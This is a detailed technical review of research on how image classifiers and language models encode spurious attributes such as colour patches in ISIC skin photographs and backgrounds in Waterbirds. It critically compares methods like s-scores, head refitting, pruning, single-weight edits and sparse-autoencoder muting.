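Le and colleagues illustrate each kind with one unit, which shows that all three exist but not how common they are. They refitted the classification head in a way that set most of its weights to zero, then looked for spurious-only units among those with zero weight and core-only units among those with large weights. They didn't sort all 2,048 units into the three kinds.

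A unit's kind may also change during training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked the last filters of a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. After the first few training steps, nearly all filters that favoured the digit over the colour kept doing so, at least at a low learning rate. Filters that favoured the colour were less stable. The comparison classes every filter as favouring either the digit or the colour, so it has no category for mixed units.

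### A score for each unit

In 2025, Le and colleagues introduced the neuron spurious score, or s-score, which measures how much of a unit's heatmap lies on the spurious attribute. The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method originally designed to show which parts of an image support a class score. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out its formula in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. With the value z of a single unit in place of the class score, it becomes

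αₖ = average over all positions of ∂z/∂Aₖ

heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Here Aₖ is the activation map of channel k, and ∂z/∂Aₖ is how much z changes with a small increase in that map at a given position.

In a ResNet, each penultimate unit is the average of its own activation map, so every α except its own is zero. If Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, as it usually does, the heatmap is just that map enlarged to the size of the image. For a standard photograph, the map has only 7 by 7 cells. The s-score of a convolutional unit therefore measures where the unit is active, as network dissection does, rather than which pixels influence it.

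Le and colleagues mark the pixels where the heatmap exceeds a threshold, then compare them with an outline of the spurious attribute:

s = average over images of (marked pixels inside the outline) / (all marked pixels)

Suppose a unit's heatmap marks 5,000 pixels in each of two photographs, with 4,500 of them on the colour patch in the first and 500 in the second. The patch's shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the unit's score is 0.5. A unit that divides its activity evenly between patch and lesion in every photograph would also score 0.5.

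The researchers used 50 random training images from each dataset and called scores below 0.2 low and scores above 0.7 high. On ISIC, the units of a ResNet-18 scored between 0 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.40. A large share scored between the low and high cutoffs, and these units tended to respond to the lesion in some photographs and the patch in others. On Waterbirds, where the outline covers the whole background, the mean was 0.45.

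A mixed unit can score high enough to look spurious-only. Only 41% of the ISIC training images contain a patch, and an image without one adds zero to the average, so a unit can score as high as 0.8 only if most of the 50 images had patches. A mixed unit of the kind described in 2023 responds to the patch rather than the lesion whenever a patch is present, so it could easily score above 0.7 even though it detects lesions in all other photographs. Telling the two kinds apart would also require looking at images without a patch.

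Le and colleagues point out that the score can also be too low. One of their units apparently responded to the patch, but it scored low because it was active along the patch's edge and little of its heatmap lay on the patch itself.

### Silencing the highest-scoring units

If some units carry only the patch, then silencing them should help the network to recognise malignant lesions that have a patch beside them. Le and colleagues tested this on ISIC by setting the head weights of all units with a score above 0.7 to zero. They did so once without any retraining, and once followed by refitting the head on equal numbers of images from each group:

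| ResNet-18 on ISIC | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, inserted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| High-scoring units silenced | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Head refitted | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Units silenced, then head refitted | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Silencing the units raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 40%, which means about 25 more of the 821 test images were classified correctly. Part of this gain may be unrelated to patches. On images without a patch, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points for malignant lesions and fell by 2 points for benign ones, as would happen if the network had become slightly more likely to classify lesions as malignant.

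The gain from 51% to 56% is better evidence, because the other groups did no worse. It is still much smaller than the 14 points gained by refitting the head alone. The experiment also had no control in which random units were removed, so we can't tell whether removing these units helped more than removing others would have.

Le and colleagues conclude that the network partly separates the patch from the lesion, but that the score doesn't identify all the units for the patch. Some of the patch's remaining influence probably comes from the many units in the middle range, which this test left in place.

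### Refitting only the head

The refitting method in the 2023 experiment is deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced. It has two steps. First, the whole network trains on the biased images in the ordinary way. Then the researchers discard the head and fit a new one to a small dataset in which all groups are the same size, leaving every other layer unchanged. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the new head minimises

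sum over images of log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The first part penalises wrong or uncertain answers, and the second adds λ times the size of each weight. A unit's weight stays at exactly zero unless using the unit would reduce the first part by more than it increases the second. Kirichenko and colleagues included the second part because the balanced dataset is small compared with the number of units. They fitted the head ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights.

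With this method, Kirichenko and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. They also raised a language model's worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% on online comments, where mentions of identity groups are the spurious attribute. On ISIC, Le and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 37% to 71%, although average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%.

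After refitting, 80% of the weights in the new ISIC head were zero. The mean s-score was 0.40 before refitting and 0.39 after, so refitting had removed high-scoring and low-scoring units alike, not just the units for the patch.

A zero weight is poor evidence of what a unit encodes, because if ten units carry nearly the same information about the lesion, the penalty can keep one and drop the other nine. The number of surviving units also seems to depend more on the data than on the network. The ISIC heads kept similar numbers of units from layers of very different widths: about 80 of 2,048 in the ResNet-50 from 2023, 100 of 512 in the ResNet-18 and 85 of 768 in a vision transformer. One likely reason is that the balanced datasets were small (240 photographs in the 2023 study), and a head with this penalty rarely needs more non-zero weights than it has images to fit.

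The mean s-score has a weakness here too, because it counts every surviving unit equally, whatever its weight. The new head might rely mainly on core units and give the others tiny weights. It might also use units that respond to the patch to cancel the patch's effect on mixed units, in which case keeping those units would help. Le and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, that the head learns a better combination of units rather than selecting the core ones.

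*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that balanced data matter most. Refitting the head on new images greatly improved worst-group accuracy when the groups were better balanced, but not when the images had the same group imbalance as the training set.

Refitting the head also leaves the spurious attribute in the network. Since no unit changes, a linear probe on the penultimate layer can predict the attribute exactly as accurately as before. The new head may even continue to use it, as the results from Le and colleagues in 2023 suggest:

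| ResNet-50 on ISIC | Original head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, inserted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The refitted head probably still responded to patches, because it was 18 points more accurate on benign lesions with a patch than on those without, and 13 points more accurate on malignant ones. If it had only learned that a patch means "benign", patches would have lowered its accuracy on malignant lesions. The researchers had pasted the patches into the malignant images by computer, including those in the balanced dataset, so the head may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones. This new shortcut would raise worst-group accuracy without making the network any better at recognising cancer.

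### Pruning the whole network

Refitting the head can't change the units. In *Out of spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) proposed PruSC, which can change them by removing connections in every layer. It needs no labels for the spurious attribute.

PruSC relies on the observation that images with the same spurious attribute tend to have similar values in the penultimate layer. It first sorts the training images into clusters by these values, then selects about a tenth of the images, with equal numbers from each class and examples from many clusters. Next, it freezes all the network's weights and learns a mask that keeps or drops each one, by minimising

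classification error + α × (number of weights kept) + β × contrastive loss

During training, the mask has continuous values, so the second term is a sum rather than a count. The contrastive loss is low when images of the same class from different clusters have similar representations and images from the same cluster have different ones. Minimizing this loss breaks up the clusters that the spurious attribute created. Finally, the remaining weights are trained on the selected images for another two to five passes.

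Le and colleagues later applied PruSC to their ResNet-18 on ISIC. PruSC removed 48% of the network and 65% of the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 73%, and the mean s-score fell from 0.40 to 0.18. They take this as a sign that pruning, unlike refitting the head, makes the network use the patch less.

This conclusion needs some caution, partly because a unit with no active area in an image scores zero for that image, and pruning can easily make units inactive. For example, if the 65% of units that PruSC removed counted as zeros, the mean would fall to 0.14 even if the remaining units hadn't changed.

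The last step of PruSC also changes the weights that remain. The 2024 paper tested the steps separately on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which a ResNet-18 had to recognise blond hair. Gender is the spurious attribute because few of the men are blond:

| Steps applied | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Pruning with the contrastive loss | 43.7% |
| Further training of the whole network | 78.9% |
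| Pruning without the contrastive loss, then further training | 41.8% |
| Pruning with the contrastive loss, then further training | 89.6% |

Pruning alone slightly lowered accuracy on the worst group. It helped only in combination with the contrastive loss and further training, so PruSC shows at most that a network contains a part that needs little training to work well without the spurious attribute.

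PruSC reached 73% worst-group accuracy on ISIC with a mean s-score of 0.18, and deep feature reweighting reached 71% with a mean of 0.39. The mean score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network performs when patches are misleading. PruSC's advantage is that it doesn't need examples of malignant lesions with patches. In the 2024 tests, a ResNet-50 with PruSC reached 75.1% on ISIC without them, while deep feature reweighting reached 77.7% using artificial ones. Refitting only the head on the images PruSC selected gave 48.8%.

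### Subnetworks for one group

A mask can also show whether a network has a separate part for one group of images. Le and colleagues again froze the weights of their ISIC network and trained a mask that kept 80% of them, but left one group out of the mask's training data. If the network used some weights only for that group, nothing in the mask's training would favor keeping them.

| Group | Full network | Mask trained without unpatched benign images | Mask trained without patched benign images |
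|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 18% | 93% |
| Benign, patch | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 87% | 49% |
| Malignant, inserted patch | 37% | 62% | 45% |

When benign lesions without a patch were left out of the mask's training data, accuracy on that group fell to 18%. Le and colleagues conclude that the mask had removed a component for benign lesions in general. But the patch alone perfectly separated the classes in the remaining data, because every benign image had one and no malignant image did. A subnetwork that relied mainly on the patch would also classify most lesions without one as malignant. This explanation is also incomplete, because such a subnetwork should do very badly on malignant lesions with a patch, and accuracy on those rose to 62%.

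Training the second mask only on images without patches produced a subnetwork that nearly ignored patches. The accuracy gap between images with and without a patch shrank from 20 points to 4 for malignant lesions and disappeared for benign ones. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 99% for both benign groups, but its bar chart shows 93%. The lower number fits the argument better, because benign lesions with a patch should become harder to classify once the patch no longer helps.

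Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Le and colleagues infer that the weights for the patch also carried information about malignancy, which would make them a mixed component. A simpler possibility is that the network could no longer use the absence of a patch as a weak clue to malignancy, and so classified more lesions without patches as benign. The small rise in accuracy on benign lesions without a patch, from 92% to 93%, is consistent with this. Removing a fifth of the weights might also lower accuracy somewhat whatever they encode, and a mask trained on all the groups would have been a useful control.

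### Vision transformers

Le and colleagues repeated the analysis of single units on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into square tiles and represents each by a list of 768 numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each tile's list with information from all the other tiles. Attention also updates an additional list, the class token, with information from the tiles, and the final values of the class token are the penultimate layer.

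Transformers are at least as vulnerable to the colour patches as convolutional networks. On ISIC, worst-group accuracy was 16% for ViT-B/16 and 12% for DeiT, a similar model, compared with 22% to 42% for three convolutional networks. On Waterbirds, it was 65% and 66% for the two transformers, within the convolutional networks' range of 46% to 70%.

Yet the s-scores of the transformer's units were low, and none came near 0.7. This table compares the two types of network before and after deep feature reweighting:

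| Network and dataset | Mean s-score, before and after | Head weights at zero | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 0.40, 0.39 | 80% | 37%, 71% |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 0.23, 0.26 | 89% | 16%, 76% |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 0.45, 0.42 | 52% | 46%, 82% |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 0.14, 0.14 | 37% | 66%, 86% |

Le and colleagues found no clear set of spurious-only units in the transformer. They suggest that attention lets each unit use information from the whole image, so its heatmap covers both core and spurious areas.

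The spread may also come from Grad-CAM. A penultimate unit in a transformer has no activation map of its own, so the heatmap must combine many channels of the tiles. In later layers, those tiles already contain information from elsewhere in the image. Wall and colleagues list six places in a transformer layer where researchers could take the maps, each with a different meaning, and found that most of the 175 papers they audited didn't fully explain their procedure. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on eight networks. The ranking of methods on convolutional networks didn't carry over reliably to transformers, and Grad-CAM's heatmaps were less stable under small image changes in transformers where every tile can attend to every other. The ISIC scores of 0.40 and 0.23 therefore don't really measure the same thing.

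Le and colleagues also examined the attention heads, the parallel parts of each layer that determine which tiles information is collected from. In an ISIC example, they chose a tile on the lesion and displayed which other tiles it attended to. In one layer, four of the 12 heads attended strongly to the colour patch, so the lesion tile also took in information about the patch.

Attention to a spurious attribute doesn't prove that the network uses it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identified heads that attend to written annotations on chest X-rays. Switching off the most prominent one in a ViT-B/16 had no statistically significant effect on classification (p = 0.34), and neither did switching off all three identified heads (p = 0.53). These tests could have missed a small effect, but the model evidently classified well enough with the other 141 heads.

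Transformers might also represent spurious attributes separately, but in a form that can't be seen in single units. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a transformer in terms of learned features instead of raw units. The researchers manually selected and removed one spurious feature for each of seven ImageNet classes, such as a bird feeder for "hummingbird" and eucalyptus for "koala". This fits the earlier DINOv2 results, where mixtures of units separated birds from backgrounds much better than single units did.

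### How much overlap would occur by chance?

Interpreting an s-score requires knowing what share of the image the outline covers. If a unit's heatmap were unrelated to the attribute, each marked pixel would fall inside the outline with a probability equal to that share, which would therefore also be the expected score. For example, if a colour patch covered a tenth of a skin photograph in ISIC and the background covered four fifths of a bird photograph in Waterbirds, the chance levels would be 0.1 and 0.8.

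Although the ResNet-18's two means are similar, its units favour the patch on ISIC and the bird on Waterbirds. The ISIC mean of 0.40 is four times the chance level, while the Waterbirds mean of 0.45 is well below chance. The same cut-off of 0.7 can't serve both datasets, because a unit that ignored the difference between bird and background would score 0.8 on Waterbirds and count as highly spurious.

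If the transformer's heatmaps were diffuse, they would score close to the patch's small share of the image on ISIC, as Le and colleagues suppose, but close to 0.8 on Waterbirds. The mean on Waterbirds was 0.14, so diffuse heatmaps can't explain the scores there. Either the heatmaps concentrate on the bird, or many of them are empty and count as zero.

Position could also affect the scores. Birds and lesions are usually near the centre of a photograph, while colour patches are towards the side. A heatmap method that is biased towards the centre would produce low scores on both datasets, whatever the units encode. To check for this, one could measure each unit's activity in the same area of the image when the patch is absent.

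### Methods that need no outlines

The s-score requires someone to know the spurious attribute in advance and mark it in the images. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) looked for the attribute without this knowledge. They trained a small network to classify squares, ovals and hearts, with squares more often on the left of the image. The six images with the highest score for "square" were large squares and did not reveal the link with position. The link was visible in six random images with scores near zero, since three showed other shapes on the left and some of the rest showed squares elsewhere.

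O'Mahony and colleagues then used such middle-scoring images to refit the heads of larger networks. They removed images with doubtful labels, clustered the rest and had a person choose the clusters that revealed a spurious link. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA.

Their "mid-range activations" are class scores, the outputs of the head, and they left the units in earlier layers to future work. But if penultimate units behave the same way, any method that labels a unit by its strongest activations could mislabel it, because a unit that seems core-only from its top images might still respond weakly to the spurious attribute in many others.

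*NeuronTune* (2025) examines penultimate units. It compares each unit's activations on images that the network classifies correctly with those on images it gets wrong, and suppresses the units that this comparison marks as biased. The method assumes that a unit which is more active when the network errs probably carries a misleading attribute. Comparing activations avoids the problems of heatmaps, but errors can have other causes, such as blurred photographs or wrong labels, and units that respond to these might also be marked as biased.

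## Why can changing a few channels or one weight help?

On ISIC, silencing the units that responded most to the colour patch raised worst-group accuracy by only three points. Other studies report much larger gains from small edits, in one case to a single weight. These gains are consistent with the evidence that many units carry a spurious attribute, because a classification head computes one weighted sum of all its units for each class. Changing one weight can therefore cancel the effect of an attribute that hundreds of units encode.

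### A layer with two units

Suppose a layer has only two units. Let "bird" be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and "background" be +1 for water and −1 for land:

unit 1 = bird + 0.5 × background

unit 2 = background

The head computes w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. After training on images where bird and background almost always match, both weights are 1. The score is then bird + 1.5 × background, so the background outweighs the bird. This table shows the score when only w₂ changes:

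| Image | Units 1 and 2 | w₂ = 1 | w₂ = 0 | w₂ = −0.5 | w₂ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | 1.5, 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| waterbird on land | 0.5, −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| landbird on water | −0.5, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| landbird on land | −1.5, −1 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The original head misclassifies both mismatched groups. With w₂ = −0.5, the background cancels out and the score depends only on the bird, although both units still encode the background. With w₂ = −2, the correction is too large, and the head misclassifies every bird on its usual background.

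The same trick works in a layer of any size, as long as the edited unit responds to the background, but it can add noise. In the artificial distributed layer of 100 units, water raises each unit by 0.3 and the noise is independent. If the head gives every unit a weight of 1, cancelling the background with one unit requires changing that unit's weight to −99. The unit's noise then dominates the score and increases its random variation tenfold. In the redundant layer, the same change increases the variation by only about 70%, because the edited unit also cancels some of the variation it shares with the others. So if a single-weight edit works well, the attribute is probably not spread thinly over independent units, but it could be in one unit or in a hundred redundant ones.

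### Editing one weight

Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization with Single-Weight Fictitious Class Unlearning*, made this kind of edit in trained ResNet-50s. To choose the weight, they copy the network and train only the copy's head to recognise the spurious attribute as a class of its own. They then score each connection between a unit and this head:

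score = A × G × (entropy of gradients / entropy of activations)

Here A is the unit's total activation on images with the attribute, and G is the total size of the loss gradients for the connection on the same images. The entropies measure how evenly activations and gradients are spread across the classes, so the score favours units that are active for few classes.

In the original network, they replace the weight w of the highest-scoring connection with

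new weight = −r × (Q + 1) / w + (1 − r) × w

where Q is the sum of the squares of the class's other weights and r, the neutralisation rate, runs from 0 to 1. At r = 1, the class's new decision plane is perpendicular to the old one. In the two-unit example, w and Q are both 1, so r = 0.5 gives the ideal weight of −0.5, and r = 1 gives −2, which is too much. The change can be large. For example, with w = 0.1, Q = 2 and r = 0.13, the new weight is −3.8.

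| Dataset | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3%, 93.2% | 99.7%, 95.1% |
| CelebA | 48.8%, 84.9% | 95.9%, 90.3% |
| MetaShift | 62.1%, 78.3% | 72.9%, 78.4% |

MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs whose surroundings differ between training and testing. The method changes one weight per class, so calling it a "single weight" edit slightly understates the change.

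Hakemi and colleagues chose the r with the smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Measuring this gap requires group labels, although their comparison lists the method as needing none. This way of choosing r also helps explain the gains, because it amounts to searching for the value at which the background's net effect is close to zero. Beyond that value, a different group had the lowest accuracy, as in the two-unit example.

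The edit shows where the decision can be shifted, but it is little evidence of where information is stored. In another of their experiments, changing one weight in a small network trained on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on any chosen class to almost zero and left the other classes largely intact. This doesn't mean that the network stores all its information about trucks, for example, in one unit. As with refitting the head, the edit leaves the background just as decodable as before.

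The choice of weight seems to matter. On handwritten digits, the full score removed chosen digits more cleanly than activations and gradients alone did. But the main experiments don't include a randomly chosen weight with its own best r, which would show how much of the gain depends on which weight is changed.

### Erasing connections for each class

*Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) presented EvA, a method that scores every penultimate unit separately for each class. One version, which needs some unbiased images, compares the distribution of a unit's values on biased training images of the class with the distribution on unbiased ones, and treats the unit as spurious if the two distributions differ greatly.

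The other version needs no unbiased images for training and uses what the researchers call evidence energy:

energy = −p × w × z

where z is the unit's value, w its weight for the class and p the probability that the network gives the class. The units with the lowest energy contribute most to confident answers. He and colleagues treat these as spurious because networks tend to learn simple attributes first, and spurious attributes are often simple. This is risky, since a very good bird detector would also have low energy.

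Both versions set the class's weights for the selected units to zero and refit the remaining weights. The table compares them with deep feature reweighting, which refits the head without first setting any weights to zero. BAR contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing, whose backgrounds differ between training and testing.

| ResNet-18 | Waterbirds, worst group | BAR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
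| Original | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| EvA, no extra training data | 81.3% | 73.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting, extra data | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| EvA, extra data | 86.7% | 89.4% |

With extra data, EvA gained 23 points on Waterbirds, but deep feature reweighting gained almost 20 without choosing any units to erase. Worst-group accuracy also kept rising until EvA had erased about 60% of the units per class with extra data (roughly 300 in a layer of 512), or 50% without it (roughly 250). EvA's results are therefore not evidence that only a few units carry the background.

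A unit erased for one class can still influence the decision through another class. For example, a unit with no weight for "waterbird" can still raise or lower the score for "landbird". On BAR, the classes shared relatively few of their erased units.

He and colleagues tried other scores for choosing which units to erase, but didn't test random units. Erasing the units with the most variable activations gave 64.8% on BAR, compared with 73.7% for evidence energy. The variability score correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.37) with the measure based on unbiased data, so it is a rough substitute for a random control. The comparison suggests that much of the gain in the version without extra data comes from which units are erased.

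The researchers also applied EvA to coloured digits, where every 0 in the training set was red and every 1 green. Afterwards, the classifier's answers matched the digit 97.3% of the time and the colour 51.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that EvA erased the colour feature. But any classifier that goes by the digit will match the colour about half the time when the test colours are random, even if its units encode colour perfectly.

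### Three channels and a few dozen images

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues propose that a few "critical neurons" memorise the training images with mismatched backgrounds. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, they selected the one, two or three channels with the largest weights, or the largest loss gradients for a given group. They then set these channels' weights to zero, replaced them with random numbers or added noise to them.

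Zeroing two channels changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points in a minority group, but by at most 2.15 points in any majority group in the main tests. Random replacement had similar effects, and adding a little noise had much smaller effects.

These percentages come from groups of very different sizes. A change of 11.96 points is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. A change of 2.15 points is about 75 images in the larger majority group, or 23 in the smaller one. The edits therefore changed the number of correct answers by at least as much in a majority group as among landbirds on water.

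The minority groups may also be more sensitive because their images lie closer to the decision boundary. In the two-unit example, the original scores are ±0.5 for mismatched images and ±2.5 for the others, so a disturbance of 0.6 can flip only the mismatched ones. The real network correctly classified 48% and 70% of the training images in the two minority groups, compared with 97% or more in the majority groups, so it had evidently not memorised most of the landbirds on water.

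You and colleagues also compared training and test accuracy, since memorised information should help only on training images. Zeroing the three channels with the largest weights changed accuracy for waterbirds on land by 10.7 points on training images but only 0.3 points on test images. However, the 10.7-point change amounts to 6 of 56 images. For landbirds on water, the same edit changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy (2.2 points against 1.6).

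The evidence for sensitivity is stronger on CelebA. Zeroing one channel changed training accuracy by 10.2 points on the 1,387 blond men and by at most 4.9 points in any other group. This makes a chance result less likely, but blond men could still be closer to the decision boundary.

Memorisation may play some role in shortcut learning. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) simulates a classifier trained on one core feature and one spurious feature that is easier to learn. The classifier relied on the spurious feature at first, then moved its decision boundary to the core one. When every example also had unique features, the classifier could memorise the exceptions to the spurious pattern and never made this switch. The simulation doesn't test whether the memorising happens in a few channels.

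*The Silent Majority*, a set of slides on the project by You, Dai and colleagues, reports a control in which zeroing between 0.01% and 3% of the "non-critical" neurons changed each group's accuracy by less than 0.005%. The figures are identical for all nine amounts, and far smaller than the 1.8% change that one image would make in a group of 56. These neurons apparently did almost nothing, perhaps because their weights were tiny. Channels drawn at random would be a fairer comparison.

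You and colleagues also raised worst-group test accuracy, from 64.0% to 80.9%, by fine-tuning the network to produce features similar to those of a copy with its top 0.01% of channels zeroed. The result was sensitive to timing, since starting after 30 passes through the data instead of 40 gave only 65.9%. Without a comparison to a copy with random channels zeroed, it is unclear how much the critical channels contributed.

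### Ten components of a transformer

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, removed ten components from each of six transformers. Each component is an attention head or an entire MLP layer (the block of neurons that follows attention), so it is much larger than a unit. A transformer's final representation is a sum of contributions from such components. In DeiT, the researchers separated 65 components from the last layers.

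To find the components for location, they translated each contribution into CLIP's space and compared it with words such as "sea", "forest" and "city". A component scored high if its contribution varied along these words' directions in step with the whole representation. They chose ten components linked to location but not to birds, and replaced each one's contribution with its average over Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy before and after:

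| Model | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3%, 81.5% | 78.7%, 88.6% | 98.5%, 97.1% | 99.1%, 98.0% |
| CLIP | 50.7%, 74.6% | 53.4%, 74.4% | 92.0%, 81.4% | 94.8%, 85.7% |
| DINO | 80.0%, 91.1% | 83.2%, 94.3% | 98.5%, 94.4% | 98.2%, 95.6% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7%, 98.1% | 97.1%, 97.8% | 99.4%, 98.9% | 100.0%, 99.7% |
| Swin | 83.4%, 87.1% | 89.3%, 92.3% | 98.9%, 98.9% | 99.4%, 99.4% |
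| MaxViT | 79.6%, 81.4% | 77.7%, 83.2% | 95.9%, 94.2% | 97.0%, 96.1% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues report no test with ten random components, but in all six models, both mismatched groups improved and neither matched group did. General damage to a network would be unlikely to cause this pattern, so the ten components probably supply information about the background that the classifier uses.

Changing a few components can help even if the background isn't confined to them. The researchers found that many components encode the same feature, and a large share of DeiT's could be used to retrieve pictures of forests or beaches. The improvement is even weaker evidence that the background is confined to a few units, because each component can contribute to every coordinate of the final representation. Removing one attention head can therefore change all 768 of DeiT's penultimate units.

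### Muting units after a sparse autoencoder

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), argue against silencing a network's own units, because these are usually polysemantic and silencing them would lower performance "catastrophically". They don't test this claim, and earlier results suggest that it is too general. When Le and colleagues silenced the units with the highest s-scores on ISIC, no group's accuracy changed by more than three points. EvA removes half of a class's connections and improves the result, although it refits the others. But Islam and colleagues found large losses when they zeroed 15% of a layer without retraining. The damage evidently depends on how many units are silenced, which ones, and whether the head can adjust.

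Ahsan and colleagues instead re-express the penultimate layer with a sparse autoencoder. They calculate how strongly each of the autoencoder's units, or sparse units, correlates with the presence of the spurious attribute, then set the 1% with the highest correlations to zero. The autoencoder converts the result back into ordinary penultimate values for the unchanged head. These results use 25 labelled images from each group:

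| Network and dataset | Worst group, before and after | Mean of groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9%, 83.3% | 82.7%, 90.8% |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5%, 74.9% | 71.6%, 83.0% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2%, 41.2% | 66.8%, 70.5% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6%, 52.8% | 74.2%, 78.5% |

In the ResNet-50 on ISIC, muting shrank the gap between mean and worst-group accuracy from 38 points to 8, so the network depended much less on the patch. Average accuracy on the other groups was about 84% before muting and 86% after, so muting did not damage the rest of the task. The test set has only 100 images per group, but the reduction in the gap is far too large to be due to sampling noise.

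Muting has the greatest advantage over deep feature reweighting when labels are scarce. With 25 labelled images per group, reweighting lowered the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on ISIC to 20.6%, but with 200 images per group, the accuracy after reweighting was 73.0%. On Waterbirds, however, reweighting worked better than muting for AlexNet at every number of labels.

Ahsan and colleagues report no test with random sparse units. Re-encoding a layer can also help by itself. Darbinyan and colleagues found that their autoencoder's complete output raised worst-group accuracy by six points. A comparison with the sparse autoencoder in place but nothing muted would separate the effect of re-encoding from the effect of muting.

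The number of muted units is also a poor measure of how widely an attribute is spread. For the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply as the researchers muted the first sparse units, then stayed level until they had muted more than 70%, so most sparse units seem to matter little for this task. The autoencoder can translate each sparse unit into a mixture of all 2,048 units of the original layer. Muting one sparse unit may therefore slightly change every original unit, which would remove a widely spread attribute without muting any of them.

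## How much accuracy do the top-ranked neurons of a language model keep?

Few of the image studies that silence units compare the result with silencing random units. Language-model studies do this more often, but mostly for grammatical properties such as part of speech or tense. These properties are not spurious, but they serve as a test bed here because most ranking methods were built on them and the same methods work for any labelled property.

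A probe trained on only the top-ranked fifth of the neurons usually comes within five percentage points of the accuracy of a probe trained on all of them. But a probe trained on random neurons can be almost as accurate, and the language model itself may hardly use the neurons that are useful for probing.

### From probe weights to a ranking

In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues introduced a ranking that later studies adopted. It starts from a linear probe that predicts a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the neurons of a translation model or a language model. Training the probe minimises

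prediction error + λ₁ × (sum of |w|) + λ₂ × (sum of w²)

where each w is one of the probe's weights. The λ₁ term is the same penalty as in deep feature reweighting, which can drop all but one of several near-identical neurons. The λ₂ term makes the probe divide the weight among them instead.

The probe has a separate set of weights for each label, such as "noun" or "verb", so the researchers had to merge several neuron rankings into one. For each label, they took the neurons with the largest absolute weights until these made up a small percentage of that label's total weight. They put all these neurons at the top of the list, then repeatedly raised the percentage and added any new neurons below, until they reached 100%.

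Suppose neurons A, B and C have absolute weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "noun", and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for "verb". At 50% of each label's total weight, "noun" contributes A and "verb" contributes C. At 80%, both labels add B. The final order is A and C, then B.

Antverg and Belinkov point out that this procedure gives every label about the same number of places in the ranking, even if one label has ten important neurons and another has two. In their own tests, they instead averaged each neuron's absolute weights over all labels. With either method, a neuron with large values can rank too low unless the researcher first puts all neurons on the same scale, because it needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the probe.

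### Keeping the top fifth

This table gives the probe's accuracy before and after retraining in Dalvi and colleagues' keep test, with 20% of the neurons kept. Semantic tags describe what a word refers to, such as a location or a month.

| Model and task | All neurons | Top 20%, rest zeroed | Bottom 20%, rest zeroed | Top 20%, retrained | Bottom 20%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, French parts of speech | 93.2% | 79.4% | 24.9% | 91.1% | 81.8% |
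| Translation, English parts of speech | 93.5% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| Translation, German parts of speech | 93.6% | 88.2% | 15.7% | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1% | 74.2% | 20.7% | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| Language model, French parts of speech | 92.4% | 59.6% | 24.0% | 87.8% | 77.4% |
| Language model, English parts of speech | 92.9% | 72.4% | 24.7% | 89.4% | 79.2% |
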